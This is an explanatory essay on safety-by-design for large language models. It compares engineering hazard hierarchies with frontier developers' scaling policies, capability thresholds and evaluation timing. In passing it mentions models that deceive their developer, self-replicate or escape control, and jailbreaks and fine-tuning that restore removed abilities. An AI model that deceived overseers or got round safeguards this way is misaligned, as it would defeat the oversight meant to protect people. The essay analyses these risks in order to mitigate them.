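# Safety-by-design for large language models: putting risk mitigation ahead of scaling

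## What safety-by-design means for a language model

Safety-by-design means removing or reducing a product's hazards while planning and building it, rather than adding protection once it is finished. Engineers in the chemical industry, the military and machine building developed the idea over several decades, and regulators of online services adopted the phrase in the late 2010s. For a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, it means that the developer tries to address hazards through the training data, the training method and the type of system before turning to filters and usage rules. Many advocates also demand that the developer have mitigations for a more capable model ready before training it.

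A hazard here is a property of the model or its surroundings that could lead to harm. A mitigation is any measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe. A safeguard is a mitigation that the developer places around a finished model, such as a filter, an access limit or monitoring.

### How developers make and scale a model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Before training, the parameters are random, so the predictions are worthless.

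Pretraining, the first and largest stage, changes that. The developer runs the model over a very large body of text, much of it from the web, books and computer code. At each position an algorithm compares the prediction with the token that actually followed, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have given this token a higher probability. The measure of error is the loss, an average over all N tokens:

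loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among ten tokens, so lower is better. The model learns whatever helps to predict the text, including grammar, arithmetic and, if the text contains it, how to handle dangerous pathogens.

A pretrained model only continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions. The developer makes it usable through post-training. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of requests with good replies, including refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. RL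 began as a finishing step but has become a large source of ability, especially in programming, mathematics and long tasks with software tools.

Scaling means making a model more capable by using more computation, data or parameters, in pretraining or in RL. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so doubling both the parameters and the data requires four times the computation. Better algorithms produce more capable models on the same hardware, so developers also measure effective compute, which adjusts for these improvements and lets them compare models trained by different methods.

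A developer chooses how much computation to use in training a model, but not which abilities the model gains. This makes safety harder to plan for than in a chemical plant, where doubling the size leaves the reaction the same, because a larger model may do things that a smaller one could not do at all.

### Design first, guards second, warnings last

Trevor Kletz, a safety specialist at the British chemical company ICI, gave the engineering idea its best-known form in a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Three years earlier, an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough had killed 28 people. According to Dennis Hendershot's account in CEP (2012), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, Kletz asked whether plants needed such large stocks of flammable or toxic material, whether a less dangerous material would do, and whether the process had to run so hot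 or at such high pressure. He described the idea as "the avoidance of hazards rather than their control by added-on protective equipment" (quoted in The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*).

Engineers now group the options for inherently safer design into four strategies: minimise (keep less of the dangerous substance on site), substitute (use a less dangerous one), moderate (dilute it, cool it or run the process under milder conditions) and simplify (remove needless complexity). Hendershot adds two qualifications that also apply to AI. A process can be inherently safer only with respect to a specific hazard, because a change that reduces one hazard often increases another. And some hazards cannot be removed, because the property that makes the material dangerous also makes it useful, as with gasoline's flammability. Kletz wanted designers, who had previously given no conscious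 thought to the size of inventories, to make keeping them low one of their aims, but he said he was not proposing a ban on plants with large ones.

Standards bodies turned this attitude into an ordered set of steps. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), or MIL-STD-882E, sets out a five-level order of precedence for reducing risk in defence systems. The current amended edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), keeps the aim of eliminating hazards where possible and minimising the risk where not. The reference standard for machinery is ISO 12100, which Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) reproduces as a national standard. Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a similar order for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk (European Commission, *Article 9*, consolidated text of July 2026).

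| | MIL-STD-882E | ISO 12100 | AI Act, Article 9(5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Select a design without the hazard; failing that, alter the design to lower severity or probability | Inherently safe design measures | Eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible |
| Guards | Engineered features or devices that interrupt the accident | Safeguarding and complementary protective measures | Mitigation and control measures, where appropriate, for risks that remain |
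| Warnings and user care | Warning devices; then signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Information for use, including warning signals | Information for those who deploy the system and, where appropriate, training |

A designer can eliminate the crushing hazard between two moving machine parts by making the gap wide enough for a hand to pass through unharmed or too narrow for a finger to fit. If neither is practicable, the next step is to put a guard over the gap, and the last is to add a label. Standards Malaysia puts the steps in this order because a measure built into the machine is likely to keep working, whereas even good guards fail or people bypass them, and users may ignore instructions. Only the design step can eliminate a hazard, and instructions must never replace the earlier steps. The Department of Defense applies the same view in its probability scale, where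 the last level is for accidents that can no longer occur, and training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move a hazard to that level.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act applies to a language model only when the model is part of a high-risk system. The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter. Article 9 requires the provider to test the high-risk system against predefined metrics and thresholds before it reaches the market, but does not address the period before a training run.

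### How the phrase reached software and AI

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, began its "Safety by Design" initiative for software in 2018. It aims to make user safety a standard part of development, so that companies don't have to add protections after users have been harmed (eSafety Commissioner, 2019). The initiative has three principles: service provider responsibility, user power and autonomy, and transparency and accountability. The regulator also wants companies to make safety part of their leadership and culture, which extends the idea beyond a product's technical design.

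The meaning of safety-by-design shifted as the term moved from chemical plants to social media. The hazard in an online service is mostly what users do to one another, and the design measures are features such as reporting tools and privacy settings. In *Is Safety by Design Ever Feasible in an Uncertain World*, Howell (2026) describes the regulator's framework as a request that platforms anticipate, detect and eliminate harms before they occur. Howell asks in her title whether such foresight is possible. It is harder for a language model than for a social network, because the developer does not know the product's full range of functions when training begins.

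The phrase came to cover model training in April 2024, when Thorn, an American non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, and the organisation All Tech Is Human published *Safety by Design for Generative AI*. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Stability AI committed to its principles, which cover development, deployment and maintenance. During development, the signatories undertake to keep child sexual abuse material out of their training data and to stress-test their models for the ability to produce it. Keeping the material out of the training data is much closer to Kletz's approach than a reporting button is, because a model should be less able to reproduce what it has never seen.

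### Where the analogy strains

An engineer can specify on a drawing that a valve must open at ten bar, and an inspector can check the valve against it. Developers of language models have no equivalent drawing for a model's behaviour. They specify the data, architecture, training objective and grader, and the behaviour emerges from training. It is spread over billions of parameters, and an inspector cannot tell from them how the model will respond to an unusual request.

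Safety engineers had already faced a milder form of this problem with ordinary software. The Department of Defense warns that a software function's probability of failure, unlike a pump's, cannot be estimated from historical data. It therefore grades software by how severe the worst outcome could be and how much control the software has. Where software acts autonomously and the outcome could be catastrophic, the programme must analyse requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. The developer of a language model can do only part of this, because the code that runs the model is short and reveals almost nothing about its behaviour. The developer therefore has to rely almost entirely on testing.

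A more serious difficulty is that inherent measures, which deserve priority because they last, may not last in a language model. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, lists ways a removed ability can return. A user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Someone with access to the weights can restore it by further training on a small dataset. A model may also infer it by connecting harmless pieces, such as general chemistry and an unrelated optimisation technique. Much of the knowledge is also dual-use, meaning it has both benign and harmful applications. Research on pathogens, for example, helps people develop vaccines, so a developer who deleted all of it would have a much worse model for medicine.

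The Forum reported in June 2025 that developers relied more heavily on measures applied after deployment, which they could implement and assess more reliably. This nearly reverses the engineering order. The evidence is limited because the Forum was describing its own members, who have commercial reasons to prefer a capable model with filters around it. But its technical point, that earlier measures are harder to implement and assess reliably, is fair. The case for early measures in a language model has to rest on tests of how well each one holds up, not just on an analogy with machine guarding.

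### One hazard taken down the order

Suppose the hazard is that a model could give a malicious person real help in making a biological weapon. The first choice in the military order of preference is a design without the hazard. A developer could try to achieve this through distillation, in which a small model learns selected skills from a large one. The result might be a specialised model for medical diagnosis that lacks the knowledge needed for weapons. The Frontier Model Forum classes this method as exploratory. It is unclear how well it prevents the dangerous ability from being reconstructed, and the developer would need many such models to cover the uses of one general model.

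If the product has to be a general model, the developer changes the design to reduce the risk, for instance by filtering weapons-related documents out of the pretraining data. Filtering does not count as elimination under the Department of Defense's test, because the accident can still occur if a user supplies the missing documents.

The engineered feature, the equivalent of a guard, is a second, smaller model called a classifier. It reads requests and replies and blocks those about weapons, interrupting an accident already under way. The warning device ranks next, and consists of monitoring that alerts the developer's staff when one account keeps probing the same forbidden subject. Procedures rank last. They include verifying that a person who wants the advanced biology functions works at a real laboratory, and setting terms of use that forbid other misuse.

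Training the model to refuse is hard to place on this ladder. It changes the weights, as a design measure does, but it changes only how the model responds and leaves its knowledge intact. Hendershot describes a similar difficulty in classifying a reactor strong enough to contain a runaway reaction, which some engineers class as inherent safety and others as passive protection. In CEP, he advises against worrying about the label if the design is appropriate.

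The ladder does settle some practical questions. The military standard classes any accident that could kill as catastrophic, and the Department of Defense advises against relying on procedures and training alone for such accidents, so a developer with only terms of use would fall far short. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the classifier, the monitoring or the identity check, and only the measures inside the model remain. OpenAI makes a similar point in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which says that a decision to share weights should take into account how a malicious party could modify the model, including by fine-tuning.

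### Early in development, and before the next increase in scale

"Risk mitigation ahead of scaling" combines the claim that developers should start mitigation early in building any model with the claim that they should have it in place before building a more capable one. A company could follow one without the other. It could filter its data carefully from the first day and still train a model ten times larger every year, without knowing whether the filter will work at that size. Or it could refuse to start a larger run until its classifiers and access controls were ready, but do nothing about what the model learns.

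The reasons for early mitigation and for mitigation before scaling also differ. Engineers support early mitigation because they observe that a designer has the most options at the start and that only design can eliminate a hazard. The reason to mitigate before scaling is that a dangerous ability may be present on the day a training run ends, while a good safeguard may take months to build. The Frontier Model Forum notes that lead times vary widely and that some organisations forecast risks to plan for them.

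OpenAI aims to advance mitigations before a risk has fully developed and while the model is still far from deployment, but it resists a strong version of the claim that mitigation must come before scaling. It holds that AI progresses through a continuous series of systems, and that developers make the next one safe by learning from how the current one is used. It initially held back GPT-2, an early language model, because it then thought a sudden leap might be coming and that caution was the only way to practise for it. The disagreement over scaling depends on whether the next model's hazards are similar enough to the last one's for the lessons to apply. If they are, developers who wait for complete solutions lose the best source of knowledge about those hazards. But if a training run can produce something fundamentally different, experience with weaker models may falsely reassure people.

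People who say "mitigation first" answer that question differently, and they ask for different things.

On the most demanding reading, developers should not scale until the safety problem is solved. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, applied this position to the most advanced systems in its *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). It called for a prohibition on developing AI that surpasses humans at essentially all cognitive tasks until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Under such a ban, no one has to guess which training run will be dangerous, at least once it is clear which runs the ban covers. However, there is no agreed test for when the problem is solved. Kletz, who said he was not proposing a ban, would not have gone so far for chemical plants, but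 a plant explosion leaves survivors who can redesign the plant, whereas a disaster caused by superintelligence might not leave anyone to correct the mistake.

Conditional ordering requires only that developers have named mitigations in place before a model passes a named level of ability. The written frameworks of Frontier Model Forum members take this approach in two stages. Staff first test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, they apply mitigations, evaluate how well these work, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or deployment. But a developer who discovers this only by testing a finished model has already trained it without the mitigations, so the ordering holds only from then on. To satisfy it for the training run itself, the developer needs to forecast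 how capable the resulting model will be.

With parallel ordering, safety and capability advance together. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), from the Chinese research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory, represents this as a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other, where development should follow the diagonal. Short departures are tolerable, but a path that stays below the diagonal builds up danger, and one that stays above it holds back useful technology. This is clear enough as an aspiration, but it lacks the unit a rule would need. The angle of a line depends on the scales of the axes, and safety and capability have no common measure. A company that wanted to keep building larger models could therefore nearly always choose axes that put it at 45 degrees.

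Suppose a developer plans a training run that uses ten times more computation than before, but its refusal training still fails against skilled attackers. Under strict ordering, the run does not start. Under conditional ordering, it may start if the forecast stays below the named level or if the safeguards for that level are ready. Under parallel ordering, it may start if safety work has kept pace, by whatever measure the developer has chosen. Judging a company's claim to put safety first therefore requires knowing which of these promises it made. Conditional ordering is the easiest for an outsider to check, if the company has published both the level and the safeguards.

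### Whether safety belongs to the model at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the whole approach of building safety into models. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that whether an output is harmful depends on who uses it and for what, and that the model usually lacks this information. Their example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or install malicious software. The text of a phishing email may look like any message from a bank or a marketing department, because the harmful part is the link or attachment, which the model has no access to. A model that refused to write all such emails would be useless to honest customers, but writing them would help criminals. They conclude that defences belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email providers' scanners, which can inspect the link.

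This argument is hard to rebut for phishing but less convincing for the biological weapon. Some outputs, such as a working protocol for making a pathogen more transmissible, are dangerous in almost any stranger's hands, and no later scanner can catch them. Context still matters, because a vaccine laboratory may have good reason to ask for such a protocol. How much safety can be built into the model therefore depends on the hazard, as Hendershot found for chemical processes.

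The usual reply is that developers can combine safe design with later safeguards. The engineering sequence continues after the design step, and OpenAI similarly layers its measures, training the model to behave safely and surrounding it with monitoring and information security, so that an accident requires all of them to fail. How much this reduces the risk depends on whether the layers fail independently. If an attack gets past the model's refusal training one time in ten and past the classifier one time in ten, and the failures are unrelated, it gets past both one time in a hundred. If the same disguise works against both, the combined figure may stay close to one in ten. Using different kinds of measures helps because they fail for different reasons, as a training-data filter and an identity check do.

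The objection is still partly right, because whether a model is safe depends on how it is used, who uses it and what safeguards surround it. A developer can settle some of this before a training run, including who will have access and which filters will be running. It is much harder to predict how people will use an ability that no model has had before, so a mitigation prepared for that use is partly a guess.

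## Setting the conditions for scaling before a run begins

Under conditional ordering, a model may not pass a named level of ability without named mitigations. This depends on a policy that the developer writes in advance. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such a policy in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. By December 2025, when METR last updated *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published policies.

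### From a hazard to a stopping clause

Developers begin by listing hazards. The three most common in the policies METR compared are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and automated AI research, in which models speed up the development of better models. Some companies add autonomous replication (a model that copies itself across servers and earns its own money), mass manipulation, or a model that deceives its developer.

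"Biological weapons" is too broad a category to test a model against, so the developer writes a threat model, which describes a plausible path from the model's ability to the harm. It specifies who the attacker is, what they lack and what the model would supply. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. In the first, people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, get significant help from the model in making and using a weapon of a known kind. In the second, a team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, but none of the few hundred specialists in the world who could design a new weapon with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse, and the model fills that role.

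The capability threshold follows from the threat model. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines each as the minimal set of abilities a model needs to open the path to severe harm. The developer also has to choose a baseline. OpenAI measures the help a model gives novices against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compares the second kind of attacker with one who has only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, a developer could compare each model with the one before it and find every increase small, even as the increases together crossed the threshold.

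The threat model also determines which mitigations make sense. An amateur will probably attack through the public product, so the developer needs classifiers that are hard to bypass and checks on anyone exempted from them. A well-funded team might steal the weights, so the main defence against it is computer security. Anthropic's existing safeguards against amateurs, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), combine classifiers, access controls, continual testing by people who try to break the safeguards, and security controls.

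Finally, the developer states whether missing mitigations will halt public release, the company's own use of the model, or training. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon and xAI had only conditions for halting deployment. Only the conditions for halting development put mitigation ahead of scaling, because a company that just postpones a release has already made the more capable model and may be using it internally.

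### Thresholds of ability and thresholds of risk

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold sets the highest tolerated probability of a given harm, such as a one in 10,000 chance per year that the model contributes to an attack that kills a thousand people. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations use limits of this kind. Risk thresholds are attractive for AI too because people care about the risk itself, and because such limits would let a developer offset a more dangerous ability with a better safeguard.

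The probability is hard to estimate. If 50 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, one in ten gets past the model's safeguards, and the model's help raises such a group's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, then the model adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.009 = 0.045 expected attacks a year, or about one every 22 years. If only five groups try, it adds about one every 220 years. Nobody can say with confidence how many groups would try, and there is no long record of accidents to learn from, as there is in aviation. Setting a capability threshold requires only one part of this calculation, how much the model helps, which a developer can at least try to measure with its own tests. This is probably the main reason companies prefer capability thresholds. A less flattering reason is that a published figure for tolerated deaths would be very hard to defend.

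Setting a capability threshold involves an unstated judgement about risk. Some of the texts come close to stating it. Google DeepMind's first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons requires that the model's help result in additional expected harm "at severe scale", which describes a risk without giving a number. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models asks for measurable tiers based on capabilities and lets companies add risk estimates. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument, known as a safety case, that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The word "significantly" takes the place of the number that a risk threshold would contain.

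### What the policies require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the most explicit about when safeguards are required. It sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, for instance by enabling a novice to create a known biological threat. It is Critical if it opens an unprecedented route to such harm, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. OpenAI requires appropriate security controls for a High model during development and robust safeguards before deployment. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

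At the High level of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may train a model before finishing its safeguards, as long as it keeps the weights secure and doesn't deploy the model. Mitigation has to accompany training only at the Critical level, and only after someone has noticed that the model under development has reached that level. This second version of the framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal requirements and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

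For every threshold, Anthropic's policy now lists both the mitigations Anthropic plans to carry out regardless of other companies and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt to keep catastrophic risk low. The two lists differ most for automated research, where Anthropic recommends that every developer be able to argue that even state-backed thieves and malicious insiders, including the company's chief executive, could not cause a catastrophe with the model. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical development activity and have AI search the logs, assess its models' alignment systematically, improve its testing of safeguards, and publish the results. These projects are sensible, but a company could complete them all without meeting the recommended standard. The table of thresholds also has no separate row for cyberattacks, a category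 METR still listed for version 2.2 of the policy.

The texts from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the table below are the editions that METR compared in December 2025.

| Policy | Thresholds | If mitigations are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Must delay development and deployment only at the automated-research level, and only in two competitive situations |
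| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High and Critical levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | High: no deployment. Critical: safeguards required during development too |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Critical Capability Levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment | Has conditions for halting both deployment and development |
| Meta | Moderate, high and critical risk in cybersecurity and in chemistry and biology | Stops development if a model reaches the critical level and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
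| xAI | Numerical benchmarks for malicious use and loss of control | Has conditions for halting deployment only |

Meta defines its risk thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If another company's model already enables the same attack, Meta could argue that its own model cannot reach the threshold. The xAI policy has the most numbers, but they belong to procedures that xAI "may utilize", which commits the company to very little.

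### How the promise to pause became conditional

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, was close to a pure form of conditional ordering. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the policy required a set of mitigations for each level of ability, and Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level. A revision in October 2024 made the testing rules more flexible but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

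Version 3.0, a complete rewrite dated 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional commitment. Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. Total risk depends on all developers, so if one paused while others went ahead with weak mitigations, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. According to *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* in The Indian Express, the company also cited the speed of AI development and the lack of federal consensus on regulation.

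The policy's remaining obligation to delay is in an appendix and covers two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and it must delay until it matches them.

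These conditions are narrower than they look. The policy counts a model as "highly capable" only if it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help amateurs make biological weapons does not trigger the obligation, although Anthropic plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections for it. The first obligation begins only when there is clear evidence that Anthropic has a lead, but it ends as soon as Anthropic stops believing that it has one. Neither obligation applies when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. Anthropic made explicit in April 2026 that it can still pause in any circumstances it chooses, but it has not promised to.

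Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on. He thinks this makes future commitments harder to trust, including those that companies and governments would need to coordinate a slowdown. In a second post he called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the rewrite inside Anthropic, maintains that the strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and that aspirational goals work better.

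The collective action argument has some merit, because a pause by one company does little good if the others replace its models with more dangerous ones. But it justifies only a narrower exception, for cases in which pausing would make the world less safe, and the rule could have required Anthropic to show this before using the exception. As written, Anthropic can use the exception whenever it lacks a clear lead. If every developer adopted the same rule, none of them would have to delay in a close race.

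OpenAI had moved in this direction earlier. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that under the April 2025 framework OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's exception instead depends on how close its rivals are.

### How early preparation has to start

A stopping clause is easier to honour if it never has to operate, so the developer wants the mitigation finished before the model reaches the threshold. Suppose that an ability doubles every D months, on some measure such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, and that the mitigation takes L months to build. During those L months the ability doubles L/D times, which means that it grows by a factor of

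2^(L/D)

Preparation has to start early enough that the mitigation is ready before the model reaches the dangerous level. If the model's ability doubles every four months and the mitigation takes six, work has to start while the ability is still a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, below that level. A developer who waits until the model is at half the dangerous level has four months left and finishes two months late. If the mitigation takes a year, the factor is 8.

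One of Anthropic's projects gives an idea of a realistic L. In February 2026 the company set itself the goal of developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards) that performed at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed the work on 6 October, about seven and a half months later and ahead of its January 2027 target. With a four-month doubling time, seven and a half months corresponds to a factor of 3.7.

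The factor is very sensitive to the pace of progress. In a study of Anthropic published in November 2026, METR found that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If a dangerous ability that used to double every four months sped up by the same ratio, it would double about every 2.1 months. The factor for a six-month mitigation would then rise from 2.8 to about 7, with a range of 5 to 18 across the confidence interval. This is only an illustration, since a general index may not track the ability to design a pathogen, and some abilities may appear suddenly instead of doubling steadily. Still, mitigations that were early enough in 2025 may not have been early enough a year later.

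The developer also has to know where the model stands, which it learns only by running an evaluation. In the worst case, a model is just outside the safety margin at one evaluation, so nobody starts preparing, and the model keeps improving until the next one. If the model can grow by a factor of g between evaluations, the margin has to be g × 2^(L/D).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute. Anthropic's early policy set the interval at a fourfold increase, or three months if that came sooner. For simplicity, we can assume that ability grows in proportion to effective compute and that both double every four months. (Anthropic's policy illustrates ordinary progress with a ninefold increase in effective compute in one year, or a doubling every 3.8 months.) Ability then grows by a factor of 2.8 during a six-month mitigation,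 so checks at every 2× require a margin of 5.7 (2 × 2.8), and checks at every 4× require 11.3.

Anthropic's early policy also specified a 6× buffer between a model that passed its tests and the threshold. At the assumed pace, effective compute grows sixfold in 10.3 months. The table shows how much of that time is left for preparation if the model was just outside the buffer at the previous check.

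| Interval between checks | Longest wait | Time left for preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Every 2× of effective compute | 4 months | 6.3 months |
| Every 4× of effective compute | 8 months | 2.3 months |
| Every three months | 3 months | 7.3 months |
| Every six months | 6 months | 4.3 months |

Across successive models, Anthropic's three-month limit gave better protection than its 4× rule. When the company extended the limit to six months in October 2024, it cut the guaranteed preparation time by three months, which left too little for a mitigation that takes six months.

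Within a single large run, the compute rule matters more than the three-month limit. A 100-day run that uses ten times the previous model's computation at a steady rate passes 2× on day 20, 4× on day 40 and 8× on day 80. Staff would examine the model on all three days if checks came at every doubling, but only on day 40 if they came at every fourfold increase. Computation would then grow by another factor of 2.5 before the run ended. The three-month limit would add a check only around day 90, when most of the computation has been used.

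All of this assumes that a developer can measure how far a model is from a threshold. Anthropic found that it could not do so reliably. In its 2024 review, it acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed the evaluations in one domain to establish the 6× buffer, and had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. It then removed the number from the policy because it judged that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise one. That was honest, but it left the policy requiring models to stay "sufficiently far" from a threshold without specifying a distance.

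### How thresholds fail in use

Much of the weakness comes from vague wording. The thresholds use phrases such as "significantly help" and "meaningful counterfactual assistance", and competent evaluators can disagree about whether a test result meets them. The mitigation requirements are also vague. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical online forum post, objects that the sections on safeguards generally state no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Numerical benchmarks like xAI's avoid this ambiguity, but a benchmark score may not reliably predict what an attacker could do with the model.

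Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to remove the vagueness. A company reaches it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress becomes twice as fast as both the pace the company would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest pace it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. This doubling must plausibly be due in substantial part to automation, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

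In February 2026 Anthropic described the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that "progress" could refer to either the models' abilities or the researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant the models' abilities. In July it added that a constant overall pace would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

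The measurement then proved too imprecise to establish whether the threshold had been crossed. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written with the help of a bot, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted report. It also says that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the later evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. The confidence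 interval for the acceleration runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so whether a safety obligation applies is a matter of judgement.

Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He may well be right, which means that the public is least likely to see the evidence for the most serious threshold.

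On 10 November 2026, in a revised prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. According to the filing, as quoted by Zinner, the company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current ones. A forecast is the right basis for conditional ordering because benchmark trends appear only after the research that caused them. Anthropic admitted in the same series of filings that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. If METR's suspicion about July is correct, the determination came almost four months late, about one doubling at the pace assumed above. The jailbreak-finding method, one of the mitigations planned for this threshold, was ready five weeks before the determination but nearly three months after the July date.

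OpenAI had even less warning. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its evaluations had indicated the advance over the preceding few days, and it had reached the conclusion the night before. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards during development at the Critical level, but by then Astra was already capable enough to raise the question. OpenAI announced this promptly, but it had to respond to the ability instead of preparing for it.

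Evaluations can also underestimate a model's abilities if elicitation, the work of drawing out those abilities, is weak. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts, although it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. A weakly elicited model appears further from the threshold than it is, which uses up the safety margin before anyone notices. The problem is growing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these abilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

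Developers also revise the conditions they set. The same review found that Anthropic had completed one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and the new policy doubled the interval. Anthropic explained that the short deadline had led to rushed tests, which is reasonable, but the arithmetic above shows the drawback of the change. The July 2026 amendment on a constant pace of progress took effect a week before the date when METR thinks the models may have crossed the threshold. Anthropic had a sound argument for this change too, since a steady trend does not suggest runaway progress. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025, and *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, argued in response that a developer should track risks long before they become problems.

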